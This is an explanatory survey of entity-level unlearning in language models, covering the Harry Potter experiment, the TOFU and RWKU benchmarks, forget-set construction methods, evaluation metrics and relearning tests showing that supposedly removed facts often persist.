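# Entity-level unlearning: removing everything a language model knows about a person or thing

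## What it means to remove an entity from a model

A language model learns from text, and what it learns about any one person, company or fictional character is scattered across billions of numerical parameters. Machine unlearning means changing the trained model to remove a chosen part of that knowledge. Retraining from scratch without the unwanted text would be cleaner, but few developers will pay for that. Llama2-7b, a small model from Meta, took more than 184,000 processor-hours to train, according to *Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023). In entity-level unlearning, the model should lose everything it knows about one entity and keep everything else.

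People mostly want to remove an entity from a model to protect privacy or copyright. Data-protection law in Europe and California gives individuals a right to demand erasure of their data. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) consider a private person who appears in a single Wikipedia article and does not want a chatbot to answer questions about them. A rights-holder may want a whole character removed, not only certain passages. Such requests name a person or thing without listing the sentences to remove. In *From Anchors to Supervision*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that people should not have to provide such a list, since submitting sensitive facts for deletion exposes those facts a second time.

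### The attempt to remove Harry Potter

In October 2023, Eldan and Russinovich of Microsoft tried to remove knowledge of the Harry Potter books from Llama2-7b. They listed about 1,500 expressions peculiar to the books, with a generic substitute for each ("Hogwarts" became "Mystic Academy"), and recorded the model's next-word predictions on the substituted text. They also trained a copy of the model further on the books, to identify the words that only someone who had read them would expect. Then they fine-tuned the original model, which means training it a little further, until it made the generic predictions on the real text too. The fine-tuning took about one processor-hour. Afterwards the model described Harry Potter as a British actor, writer and director, and its scores on common benchmarks had dropped by less than three points.

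They announced that they had effectively erased the model's ability to recall Potter content, and released the model so that others could look for remnants. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, got it to answer that Hedwig is a white owl and that Hagrid's giant spider is called Aragog. They had screened 1,000 questions for the 103 on which the unlearned model looked most like the original, so their results don't estimate how often the model leaks. Shostack (2024), in *The Boy Who Survived*, got two explicit mentions of Harry Potter with only ten prompts, though one credited the series to Terry Pratchett. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reports that questions in Russian easily elicited the facts.

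How much this matters depends on what the unlearning was meant to remove. Eldan and Russinovich aimed to imitate a model never trained on the books, and they note that the leaks they themselves found were the kind of information anyone could get from Wikipedia. They list losing knowledge of the Wikipedia article about the books as a possible unwanted side effect. A model could therefore pass their test and still correctly identify Harry Potter. Removing the character entirely would require removing the Wikipedia-level knowledge too.

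### The definition

Ma, Feng and colleagues (2024) formally defined the task of removing a whole entity from a model. They posted their paper in June 2024 as *Rethinking Entity-level Unlearning for Large Language Models* and published it at the COLING conference in January 2025 as *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models*.

Their definition rests on a distinction between two sets. The target set, $S_T$, contains all the knowledge about the entity in the model. The forget set, $S_F$, contains the examples about the entity that the developer actually has to work with. An unlearning method $H$ runs on the forget set and turns the old parameters $\theta_t$ into new ones, $\theta_{t+1}$. The test $E$ then runs on the target set:

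$$\theta_{t+1} \leftarrow H(\theta_t, S_F), \qquad \text{Score}_{\text{forget}} = E(\theta_{t+1}, S_T)$$

In instance-level unlearning, the more common task, the developer starts with a list of facts or passages to remove, and both the method and the test use that list. $S_F$ and $S_T$ are therefore the same, so a method that only suppresses the listed items can still score perfectly. For an entity, the list is almost never complete. Suppose a model knows 300 things about a singer and the developer has collected 20 of them. A perfect score on those 20 doesn't show whether the model has also forgotten the other 280, which it must do for the singer to be removed.

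Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* that researchers usually convert an entity-level request into an instance-level one by collecting examples about the entity and unlearning those. The definition allows this, provided the result is not graded on the same examples.

The term "entity-level unlearning" was in use before the definition. Maini and colleagues distinguished "entity level" from "instance level" unlearning in January 2024, and *Opt-Out* (June 2024) has the term in its subtitle. Maini and colleagues also said that finding a forget set is a separate problem, which they left aside. Ma and colleagues' contribution was to build that problem into the task by allowing $S_F$ and $S_T$ to differ.

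The two formulas have no term for the knowledge the model should keep. Examples of that knowledge make up the retain set, which many methods train on to limit the damage. Neighbours, which are entities closely related to the target, such as another singer of the same generation, are most at risk.

### Whose fact is it?

"All knowledge about the entity" is ambiguous because a fact can involve more than one entity. If Taylor Swift is the entity to remove, the answer to "Which artist released Blank Space in 2014?" could count as a fact about the singer or about the song. If the model keeps it as a fact about the song, anyone can rebuild Swift's discography by asking about one title after another. Removing it as a fact about Swift leaves the model knowing the song but not who sang it. Li and colleagues, from whom the example comes, treat it as a fact about the singer. Their method puts a question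 in the forget set when its answer is the target, and in a set of protected neighbours when its answer is someone else, such as Ed Sheeran.

Facts that two people share are harder to classify. In an example from *Erasing Without Remembering* (2025), a model that has unlearned the answer to "Who is the son of Prince Charles?" should also stop naming Charles as Prince William's father. That makes sense if Charles is the one to remove. But William is then a neighbour, and the model should surely still know who his parents are. Losing the fact therefore counts as success in a test of whether Charles was removed, but as damage in a test of whether knowledge of William was preserved. No method can satisfy both tests, so whoever writes them has to decide whether the model should keep the fact.

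Text can also identify an entity without naming it. Shostack asks what it would take to remove Mark Russinovich, co-author of the Harry Potter paper. If a model is asked about the discoverer of the Sony rootkit (hidden software on music CDs) and mentions the book *Windows Internals*, it has plainly connected two facts about Russinovich, even though his name never appears. *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (2026) includes tests of this kind, which replace the real name with aliases, clues and masked names. One of its prompts describes a hidden entity as a pop singer with re-recorded albums.

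### Three ways to draw the line

The simplest way to decide what to remove is by the entity's name. Yamashita, Ito and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models*, define the data to forget as every training text that contains the name. Standard name-recognition software can apply this rule if the training data is available. The rule covers a text that credits "Blank Space" to Swift, and one that calls Charles the father of William. As they concede, it misses every text that describes the entity without naming it. It also includes long documents that mention the name once in passing.

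*Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (Yamashita, Yamanaka et al., 2025) writes each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Harry Potter, defeated, Voldemort). Removing an entity means removing every triplet that has it as the subject or object. This gives two things to test. If the entity is Harry Potter, the model should not answer "Harry Potter" when asked who defeated Voldemort, and it should not answer "Hogwarts" when asked where Harry Potter studied.

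Allowing the entity at either end of a triplet keeps the boundary from depending on which way a fact is written. *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* (2026), a benchmark for models that read images as well as text, uses only triplets with the entity as subject. That rule includes (Taylor Swift, released, Blank Space) but excludes (Blank Space, performer, Taylor Swift), although they are the same fact. The either-end rule includes both. It still leaves out descriptions that never use the entity's name and anything that does not fit into a triplet, such as an author's prose style.

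Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, drop the restriction on form and ask for each fact under many phrasings. They fix 25 facts for each topic and put three kinds of question about them:

- A direct question names the topic: how many seconds after liftoff did the Challenger break apart?
- A reverse question gives the fact and asks for the topic: which space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff?
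- An indirect question leaves the name out: after how many seconds into the flight did the disaster of January 1986 occur?

They also paraphrase the questions, and count a fact as forgotten only if no version of any question brings it out. The choice of questions can change whether a method appears to work. They ran RMU, which pushes the model's internal response to a topic in a random direction, on a small Llama model, using training data from an earlier benchmark. Direct questions then recovered 4 percent of the facts, direct and indirect questions together recovered 80 percent, and reverse questions recovered all of them, the same as before unlearning. Models that also take images can be questioned in more ways, and *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (2026) reports results for its four families of questions separately, because a fact that one family fails to recover may still be recovered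 by another.

The three boundaries largely agree on the two disputed facts. A text about Blank Space usually names its singer, a triplet has Swift at one end, and the question about the song is a reverse question about a fact on Swift. Removing an entity therefore removes some knowledge about its neighbours under all three boundaries, and a test of what survives has to leave out those shared facts. The boundaries differ mainly on descriptions without a name, which only the boundary around facts under any phrasing covers. That boundary comes closest to "all knowledge" and to what a person who asks for erasure presumably wants, but it needs a list of facts to start from. Peleg and colleagues could write one because their topics are events and episodes, such as the Challenger disaster or Britney Spears's conservatorship, not whole entities.

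### Why the experiments use invented people

Nobody can list everything a model knows about a real entity. Outsiders rarely have the training data, and even a developer who has it would need to find every passage that bears on the entity, including those that do not name it, and then work out which ones the model learned from. Ma and colleagues instead build a forget set by questioning the model. But this finds only what someone thought to ask about, so using it to measure total forgetting would be circular.

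They solve this with a pseudo-entity, an invented person who appears only in the fine-tuning data. Since the model has no other source of facts about that person, the experimenter can read $S_T$ directly from this data.

The invented people come from TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, which *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls the de facto testbed of the field. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write 20 question-answer pairs for each of 200 fictitious authors. An early batch of 50 authors were too alike, with birth years clustered around 1975 and book titles full of "echoes" and "whispers". So they fixed each author's birthplace, birth year, genre, parents' occupations and other attributes in advance, and took words for the book titles from a list of real books. The benchmark task is to remove 2, 10 or 20 authors at once, given the exact forget set. Ma and colleagues instead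 remove one author at a time, average over 20 authors, and compare a forget set identical to the target set with one they get by questioning the model.

This means the target set contains every fact the model was taught about the author, but not every way of phrasing those facts. Maini and colleagues told GPT-4 to put the author's full name in every question, so nearly all the tests give the name and ask for a fact. A model could pass them and still be able to identify the author from a description. Results may also differ for a person the model learned about from thousands of web pages rather than 20 question-answer pairs.

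Ma and colleagues report five scores. Forget quality is a statistical comparison with a model that was never trained on the author. The other four are simpler: ROUGE-L, probability and accuracy should fall on the target set, while model utility, which they compute on other questions, should stay steady.

- ROUGE-L is the share of the true answer's words that the model's own answer reproduces in the same order. Llama2-7B-Chat scores 0.38 on the TOFU questions before it has seen any of the authors, and 0.98 after fine-tuning, so a leftover score of 0.3 need not mean leftover knowledge.
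- Probability is the likelihood that the model assigns to the true answer, $P(a|q)^{1/|a|}$, where the exponent corrects for the answer's length.
- Accuracy is the share of questions on which the model rates a reworded true answer above five false ones; blind guessing would get one in six.
- Model utility is the harmonic mean of nine numbers, namely these three scores on the retain set, on questions about real authors and on questions about world facts, and a single value near zero is enough to drag it down.

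## Removed or only suppressed: five methods tested on invented authors

Ma and colleagues fine-tuned two models, Llama2-7B-Chat and Microsoft's smaller Phi-1.5, on all 200 TOFU authors. For each of the 20 authors to be removed, they ran every unlearning method twice, once on the target set and once on a constructed forget set of the same size. They built the constructed set by questioning the model, starting with only the author's name. They tested both runs on the target set, so the gap between the results shows how much less effective unlearning is when you don't already know what the model knows about the author.

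### Questioning the model

The construction has three steps:

1. The researchers give the model the author's name and some examples, and ask it to write questions about the author. They keep a question only if it contains the name and doesn't repeat an earlier one.
2. The model answers each question by greedy decoding, which means always taking the likeliest next token (a word or piece of a word).
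3. The model judges whether its own answer is correct, choosing between "Yes" and "No". The researchers ask five times, shuffling the order of the options, and keep the pair only if the model picks "Yes" every time.

Shuffling the options guards against a model that always picks the first one, but not against one that tends to agree with whatever it reads. If the model makes up a prize for the author, the made-up prize can pass all five checks, and unlearning it won't necessarily remove the real one.

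### The five losses

Write $L(S)$ for the usual training loss, the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the answers in a set $S$. Ordinary fine-tuning makes it smaller. The five methods minimize these quantities instead:

- Gradient ascent minimizes $-L(S_F)$, which makes the answers in the forget set less and less likely. This quantity has no lower limit, so a long enough run wrecks the model's language altogether.
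- Gradient difference minimizes $-L(S_F) + L(S_R)$. The second term is ordinary training on the retain set $S_R$.
- KL minimization replaces that second term with a penalty, $\mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{old}} \,\|\, P_{\text{new}})$, which grows as the model's predictions on the retain set drift away from the original model's.
- Preference optimization minimizes $L_{\text{DPO}}(S_F^{\text{idk}}) + L(S_R)$. The first term comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard way to train a model to prefer one answer over another. Here it rewards the model for preferring a refusal such as "I don't know" to the true answer.
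- Negative preference optimization with a retain term (NPO-GD) minimizes $L_{\text{NPO}}(S_F) + L(S_R)$ and needs no substitute answer. For a question $q$ with answer $a$, the first term is $\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{P_{\text{new}}(a|q)}{P_{\text{old}}(a|q)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$, where $\beta$ is a constant. It behaves like gradient ascent with a brake, because the push fades as the answer becomes unlikely.

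The retain set consists of general-knowledge questions from a trivia collection that both models could already answer. It has no questions about the other invented authors. It is also one of the three sets used to measure model utility, so a method that trains on it is trained on part of the utility test. That is probably why three of the utility scores below are higher than the untouched model's.

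### The results

These scores are for Llama2-7B-Chat, averaged over the 20 authors. The first number in each cell comes from unlearning on the target set and the second from unlearning on the constructed set.

| Method | Probability | ROUGE-L | Accuracy | Forget quality | Model utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.63 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 / 0.04 | 0.23 / 0.19 | 0.23 / 0.43 | 0.17 / 0.10 | 0.57 / 0.53 |
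| Gradient difference | 0.12 / 0.11 | 0.37 / 0.28 | 0.40 / 0.45 | 0.36 / 0.12 | 0.68 / 0.55 |
| KL minimization | 0.00 / 0.04 | 0.11 / 0.18 | 0.21 / 0.43 | 0.24 / 0.10 | 0.55 / 0.53 |
| Preference optimization | 0.35 / 0.38 | 0.01 / 0.04 | 0.52 / 0.51 | 0.30 / 0.28 | 0.72 / 0.73 |
| NPO-GD | 0.03 / 0.51 | 0.30 / 0.50 | 0.32 / 0.53 | 0.53 / 0.09 | 0.61 / 0.53 |

NPO-GD has by far the largest gap between the target set and the constructed set. Its forget quality is 0.5253 with the target set, the best in the table, and 0.0875 with the constructed set, the worst of any method. After unlearning on the constructed set, the model still reproduces half the words of the true answers. On Phi-1.5, forget quality falls from 0.5104 with the target set to 0.0794 with the constructed set, where accuracy is 0.60, compared with 0.61 before unlearning. Ma and colleagues suggest that current methods concentrate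 on the forget set itself and don't generalize to the rest of the entity. NPO's loss fits this explanation, because it changes the model less once the listed answers are unlikely, so facts that nobody listed remain in the model.

The constructed set doesn't do worse on every score. After gradient ascent, Llama2's ROUGE is lower with the constructed set than with the target set, and after gradient difference both ROUGE and probability are lower. This isn't evidence of better forgetting, since a ROUGE of 0.19 is only half of what Llama2 scored before it was trained on any of the authors. Maini and colleagues print a reply from a model unlearned with KL minimization that breaks off into "running running running", and a reply like that scores low on ROUGE whatever the model knows. Accuracy suggests that the constructed set leads to less forgetting. After gradient ascent, the model rates the true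 answer highest for 43 percent of questions with the constructed set, compared with 23 percent with the target set.

Ma and colleagues describe model utility as similar across the two forget sets. That is fair for KL minimization and preference optimization, but with gradient difference, utility drops from 0.68 to 0.55. On Phi-1.5, all five methods do worse on every measure of forgetting with the constructed set.

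### How much forget quality can detect

Forget quality starts from the truth ratio. For each question, it compares the average probability of five false answers $\hat a$ with the probability of a reworded true answer $\tilde a$, correcting for length as before:

$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{\hat a} P(\hat a|q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a|q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

The ratio should be well below 1 for a model that has learned the fact, and higher for a model that was not trained on the author, since it has little basis for favouring the true answer. The researchers compute the 20 ratios for the unlearned model and for a reference model that they fine-tuned on TOFU without that author.

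The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test then compares the two sets of ratios. For any cut-off, one can ask what share of each model's ratios lies below it, and the test takes the largest difference between those shares, $D$. Forget quality is the p-value, the chance of a difference at least that large if both sets came from the same distribution. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) gives an approximation for $n$ questions:

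$$p \approx 2\exp(-nD^2)$$

With 20 questions, $p$ falls below the usual 5 percent threshold only when $D$ is greater than about 0.43. The two models can therefore differ by 8 questions out of 20 at some cut-off and still count as indistinguishable. With 400 questions, $D$ would only need to exceed about 0.10. Maini and colleagues ran the test on 400 questions with a Llama-2-7B that had not unlearned anything, and got a p-value of $2.4 \times 10^{-19}$, which corresponds to a $D$ of about 0.33 by the approximation. The same $D$ on 20 questions would give a p-value of about 0.2, so the model would easily pass the test without having unlearned anything.

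Forget quality "measures detectability rather than magnitude", as *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) puts it, so a score of 0.53 doesn't mean that the model has forgotten half of what it knew. Passing the threshold doesn't mean much either at this sample size. Untouched Phi-1.5 already passes with an average of 0.0655, and after gradient ascent on the constructed set it averages slightly less, 0.0626. Every unlearned Llama2 in the table also passes, including the one that still reproduces half the words. When Maini and colleagues tried to remove two authors at once, which gave them 40 questions, none of their four methods ever passed, even after ten rounds of training. Averaging makes the scores even harder to interpret, because a mean of 0.09 could come from two authors near 0.9 and eighteen near zero.

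Asking more questions would not fix everything, because the score also depends on which wording of the answers is tested. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) used gradient ascent to remove two TOFU authors from a Llama 3.1 model. The logarithm of forget quality rose from −20.73 to −5.03, a large improvement though still short of a pass, but the model still gave answers about the two authors word for word. The usual test scores reworded answers, which had become less likely, while the original wording had not. When the researchers scored the original wording instead, the figure was −31.05.

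Ma and colleagues report each method's results at the first peak of its forget quality. Finding that peak requires the target set and a reference model, and an operator who had either would have little need to build a forget set by questioning the model. The results for the constructed set therefore depend on stopping the run at the right moment, which someone removing a real person would have to guess. The rule also means that the two numbers in each cell may come from runs of different lengths, which could explain some of the odd ROUGE scores.

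The gap for NPO-GD is still credible despite all this, because it also appears in probability, ROUGE and accuracy. The gap for preference optimization, 0.30 against 0.28, is too small to support a conclusion.

### What a refusal leaves behind

The model trained with preference optimization shows the most forgetting in its generated answers. Its ROUGE score on the target set is 0.0147, because "I don't know" shares almost no words with the true answers. Its utility is higher than before unlearning, but the utility measure doesn't capture that the model now also refuses questions about the other invented authors. However, the model still assigns the true answers a probability of 0.35, and its accuracy is 0.515, compared with 0.17 for guessing among six options.

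The 0.35 is easy to misread because it is a geometric mean over the answer's tokens, so very different models can get the same score. A model that is moderately unsure about every token could score 0.35. So could a model that almost never begins the true answer but can finish it once someone else has begun. For a 20-token answer, the score is still 0.35 if the probability of the first token drops to one in a billion while the other 19 stay almost certain.

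Accuracy is better evidence, because a habit of opening with a refusal lowers the probability of all six candidate answers together and should leave their order much the same. The model still ranks the true answer first about three times as often as chance. Some of that may be because a model that was never trained on the author could also beat chance if some of the false answers are odd. Even so, accuracy has fallen less than a third of the way from 0.655 to the level of guessing. Ma and colleagues conclude that the method makes refusals more likely but does not truly make the model forget the author. Maini and colleagues had already warned of an "illusion of forgetting", in which a model's answers become wrong while the probability of the true answer stays the same.

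After unlearning, the models did not respond like one that had never learned about the author. Cho and colleagues asked several models for the profession of one invented author's father. The reference model, which had never been trained on the author, guessed a dermatologist in Taipei, a videographer or an accountant. After gradient ascent, the model repeated the word "narratives". After DPO, it sometimes refused and sometimes answered "civil engineer". That answer seems to be retained from training, since no engineer appears among the reference model's ten most likely guesses.

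ROUGE and probability can also understate forgetting. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting the Past* that only a few words of a TOFU answer carry the fact, so a reply with the right phrasing and the wrong fact still scores well. They had GPT-4o judge whether a reply was closest to the true answer, to a false one, or to what a model without the data would output. With the target set, NPO-GD may therefore forget better than preference optimization, even though its ROUGE is 0.30 and preference optimization's is 0.01.

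### Looking inside, and teaching it again

All the scores so far come from the model's outputs. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) distinguishes suppressed behaviour from weakened internal representations, and classes most gradient-based methods as suppression. By its account, suppression holds up against people who can only send the model ordinary prompts, but may not hold up against cleverly built prompts or anyone who has the weights.

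Yamashita and colleagues looked for leftover knowledge directly, using real people from RWKU, a benchmark of 200 celebrities. They ran gradient ascent on a Llama 3.1 model until it answered no questions about the person correctly or 200 rounds had passed. Then they took the model's internal activation at the last token of the person's name and translated it into the 50 words it most resembled. The share of those words related to the person was almost the same as before unlearning. Their own method, which pushes the activation towards those of unknown names, reduced that share considerably. But when damage to other knowledge was limited, the model still answered 47 percent of the questions about the person correctly, down from 81 percent.

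Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, used DPO to train models to answer "I don't know" about two of the invented authors in TOFU. This mostly changed the later layers, which turn internal representations into words. They then computed a single direction from the difference between the model's activations before and after unlearning, and used it to steer the unlearned model as it ran. This brought back about 50 percent of the lost knowledge in a Qwen model and 90 percent in a Gemma model, with no further training. Outsiders would rarely have the earlier model needed to compute that direction. But the result is strong evidence that most of the answers were still in the weights, because one direction can hardly contain the answers to 40 different questions.

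Relearning is a rougher test. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained Yi-6B to unlearn a collection of paper abstracts and code. Gradient ascent with a KL penalty lowered accuracy on that text from 79 percent to between 66 and 71, and one brief round of fine-tuning on the forget set restored it to about 77. Fine-tuning on the forget set also teaches the text afresh, so the recovery alone doesn't prove that the knowledge had survived. The case is stronger because a tenth of the forget set was enough for recovery, and because the internal representations had barely changed after a single round of gradient ascent.

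A version of gradient difference that updates only the most influential parameters was an apparent exception. It cut accuracy on the forgotten text to 28 percent, and fine-tuning on unrelated data raised it only to 32 percent. But accuracy on the text the model was meant to keep fell from 66 to 51 percent.

In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) fine-tune on one set of examples and test on another, to avoid reteaching the tested answers. They also stop every method at the same small amount of general damage to the model. Within that limit, NPO hardly lowered the probability of answers about hazardous biology, even before fine-tuning. The standard methods did seem to suppress text about animal abuse, but fine-tuning completely undid the effect.

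Their explanation is that these methods mostly change directions in the model's activations that ordinary text also uses, and that fine-tuning restores those directions. RepSelect damps them before each update, so that the update changes features more specific to the forget set. Across three models and five datasets, the reduction in the probability of the unwanted answers after relearning was 4 to 40 times as large with RepSelect as with the best of five standard methods. One of the datasets was RWKU, so the advantage extends to facts about real people.

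## The forget set: how much of the model's knowledge it covers

Ma and colleagues suspected that the constructed forget set worked worse than the target set because it missed too much of what the model knew. To check this, they defined a score called knowledge coverage. It matches every pair in the forget set to the one target fact it most resembles. Each target fact then gets the score of its best match, or zero if no pair matched it, and coverage is the average over all target facts:

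$$KC = \frac{1}{|S_T|}\sum_{k=1}^{|S_T|} M(k), \qquad M(k) = \max_{i\,:\,m(i)=k} B(S_F^i, S_T^k)$$

Here $m(i)$ is the target fact that forget pair $i$ most resembles. $B$ is BERTScore, which compares two texts using the vectors a language model assigns to their words, so paraphrases score high.

Suppose the target set has three facts and the forget set has two pairs, with match scores of 0.9 and 0.8. If both pairs are about the author's birthplace, only the better match counts, so coverage is 0.9/3 = 0.30. If one is about the birthplace and the other about a prize, coverage is (0.9 + 0.8)/3 = 0.57.

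BERTScore measures how similar two texts are, not whether they are true. A question-answer pair that gives the wrong birthplace probably scores nearly as high as the correct pair, because the two share most of their words. The formula also needs the complete target set, so it works only for invented people.

### Better pairs or more pairs

In one experiment, Ma and colleagues kept the forget set at 20 pairs and replaced a growing share of the constructed pairs with true ones. Coverage rose from 0.31 with no replacements to 0.45, 0.60, 0.79 and 1.00 with 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent replaced. Forget quality improved for most of the five methods, while model utility stayed about the same. The amount of training did not change, so the improvement must come from the pairs themselves.

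Replacing half the pairs puts 10 of the 20 test questions into the forget set word for word, so the average would improve even if the model forgot only those 10. The improvement therefore doesn't show that covering some facts helps the model forget others.

Someone removing a real person has no true pairs to put in, and can only ask the model for more. Ma and colleagues tried this too:

| Pairs in the constructed set | Knowledge coverage | Rounds of questioning |
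|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.21 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.31 | 6.45 |
| 30 | 0.37 | 17.35 |
| 40 | 0.41 | 35.75 |

The last ten pairs took 18 extra rounds and raised coverage by 0.05, equivalent to perfectly matching one more fact out of 20. As the forget set grew, forget quality rose but utility fell for every method except preference optimization, which mostly teaches the model to refuse.

Ma and colleagues think utility fell because larger sets meant more training. They trained on each set six times in batches of two, or 30 updates for 10 pairs and 120 for 40. But the extra updates could also explain the better forgetting, so the experiment can't separate the effects of covering more facts and training longer.

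### Forgetting stays with the listed facts

*Confess What You Know* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether forgetting spreads from listed facts to unlisted ones. The researchers took a model that had learned ten facts about each of 20 TOFU authors and ran gradient ascent on five of the ten. After 60 steps, the average probability of the listed answers had dropped from 0.995 to 0.31. It had dropped to 0.62 for the omitted answers and to 0.66 for answers about authors not targeted for removal, so most of the drop for the omitted answers was general damage to the model.

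The gradients agree. Let $g_F$ be the gradient of the loss on the forget set and $g_D$ the gradient on some other set of facts $D$. One step of gradient ascent with step size $\eta$ changes the loss on $D$ by approximately

$$\Delta L(D) \approx \eta \, g_F \cdot g_D$$

A step therefore makes the model forget $D$ only to the extent that the two gradients point the same way. Kim and colleagues calculated this alignment for the omitted facts and subtracted the alignment for facts about the other invented authors. The difference stayed near zero throughout. Under gradient ascent, two facts about the same invented author are hardly more connected than facts about two different authors. This would also explain Ma and colleagues' replacement results without any spreading.

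Including facts the model never learned in the forget set also does harm. When Kim and colleagues added five such facts per author, the listed answers ended up at about the same probability as before (0.29), but answers about other authors fell to 0.41 instead of 0.66. Gradient ascent makes its largest updates on answers that already have low probability. If the model never learned a fact, there is nothing specific to remove, and the update changes weights that other knowledge depends on.

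### Getting a better list from the model

Testing such lists on real people requires questions that don't come from the list. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *RWKU*, provide them for 200 famous people, along with the person's name but no forget set. GPT-4 wrote the questions from Wikipedia pages, and the researchers kept only those that Llama-3-8B could answer. There are 13,131 in all, or about 65 per person:

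- 3,268 sentences with a blank to fill in;
- 2,879 ordinary questions;
- 6,984 adversarial questions, which try to get around the unlearning in nine ways, such as asking in another language, using an alias, offering multiple choices, or asking a reverse question (which gives facts and asks for the person).

The forget score is the average ROUGE-L over these questions, so lower is better. Another 11,379 questions give a neighbour score, which should stay high. If the target is Stephen King, the model should no longer be able to answer who wrote *The Shining*, but it should still be able to answer who plays Jack Torrance in the film.

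Jin and colleagues found that a model's own text about a person can make a better forget set than the person's Wikipedia page. When they used gradient ascent on all the weights of Llama-3-8B, training on either text lowered the forget score from 79.6 to about 42. The neighbour score fell from 90.7 to 79.0 with the model's own text, but to 68.1 with Wikipedia. They suggest that much of the Wikipedia page is irrelevant, while the model's own text is closer to what the model remembers.

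MAGE, the method that Li and colleagues proposed in April 2026, goes further in this direction. It starts from the person's name, sometimes with a short description, and asks the model ten times for statements about the person. From each reply it extracts the names, dates and other specific items, and scores each item $v$ by how often it comes up:

$$s(v) = \frac{\text{replies that mention } v}{\text{all replies}}$$

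For real people, it keeps every item that appears in at least a fifth of the replies. It then asks the model how each item relates to the person and filters the new items that come up in the same way. The result is a graph centred on the person, in which a link is stronger the more often one item leads the model to mention the other.

MAGE turns the graph into training pairs by taking random walks outward from the person. The walks favour strong links but avoid items already visited often, so they don't keep returning to the same few facts. For each link on a walk, the model writes a sentence connecting the two items and turns it into a question whose answer is the person. Walks that avoid the person supply the neighbour questions.

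Li and colleagues compared this with Ma and colleagues' way of questioning the model, which they call DirectQA. They used Llama-2-7B-Chat and eight people from RWKU, with roughly the same number of training steps for both. These are the scores as percentages:

| Unlearning method | Forget score, DirectQA | Forget score, MAGE | Neighbour score, DirectQA | Neighbour score, MAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
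| None | 67.8 | 67.8 | 69.0 | 69.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 67.5 | 53.7 | 66.7 | 63.8 |
| NPO | 68.4 | 33.0 | 67.9 | 40.4 |
| Gradient difference | 60.9 | 48.6 | 67.1 | 58.4 |
| KL minimization | 63.1 | 54.1 | 66.5 | 61.6 |

DirectQA barely changed the model, which is also why the model still knew about the neighbours. MAGE led to more forgetting with every method, but the only large improvement, with NPO, came with a 29-point drop in the neighbour score and a fall in the general trivia score from 41 to 17. Li and colleagues describe the damage to other abilities as comparable to DirectQA's, which is hard to reconcile with the NPO results.

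The results on smaller models were mixed. On Phi-3-mini, NPO with MAGE reached a forget score of 53, against 67 with DirectQA, and did no more damage to knowledge about neighbours. With KL minimization, however, DirectQA did slightly better. The two lists also differ in more than coverage, because MAGE's pairs train the model against saying the person's name. The comparison can't show how much of the improvement comes from that training.

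Li and colleagues used gradient ascent to remove two authors from a model on TOFU, where the true facts are known. Afterward, the probability of the true answers was 0.43 with the DirectQA list, 0.15 with the MAGE list and 0.04 with the true question-answer pairs. ROUGE was 0.45 with both DirectQA and MAGE, but utility was lower with MAGE (0.52) than with DirectQA (0.58).

They also checked which facts the lists contained about one of the invented authors, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. DirectQA found the birthplace and the parents' jobs. MAGE found the birthplace, the birth year, the genre, a prize and several books, but missed the jobs, probably because the graph grows through specific names and dates. MAGE also picked up a false birth year and some made-up titles, such as "Mirror of Paris".

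Such errors seem to matter little. Li and colleagues had GPT-4 label MAGE's pairs for real people as correct or incorrect, then ran gradient ascent on mixtures ranging from all wrong to all correct, and the results hardly changed. Kim and colleagues, by contrast, found that adding unknown facts did serious damage. Those facts were part of the author's profile but new to the model, whereas Li and colleagues' wrong pairs came from the model itself, which presumably assigned them a high probability. A pair is apparently useful if the model assigns it a high probability, whether or not it is true. In that case, the made-up prizes that can slip through Ma and colleagues' self-check do little harm, though they take up places that real facts could fill.

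This is also a reason to build a new list for each model. When asked about Taylor Swift, Llama-3-8B regularly gave her full name, Taylor Alison Swift, while Llama-2-7B and GPT-4o did not. Building a list takes a moderate amount of prompting. MAGE needed about 88 rounds of questions for a celebrity and 14 for an invented author, with up to ten prompts in each round.

Kim and colleagues build the list with a method called CONFS. It prompts the model for facts about the person, then for details about whatever the answers mention, such as the year a book came out. It samples several answers to each question and drops the question-answer pairs where the sampled answers conflict. They tested it by removing 20 TOFU authors with gradient ascent. The probability of the true answers about those authors fell to 0.37, compared with 0.54 when they used a simple list of recalled facts. Answers about other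 authors kept a probability of 0.62, compared with 0.53 with the simple list. The CONFS list is still a poor match for the model's knowledge, since 54 percent of its pairs concerned things the model had never learned, down from 91 percent in the simple list.

For real people, a fixed set of relations such as birthplace and occupation can also improve the list, because the same kinds of facts come up for most of them. In their work on knowledge triplets, Yamashita and colleagues had the model list facts about 30 real people, first freely and then by going through such a set. The fixed relations raised coverage, the share of test facts known to the model that appeared in its lists, from 38 to 88 percent on Mistral-7B and from 43 to 87 percent on Llama-3.1-8B.

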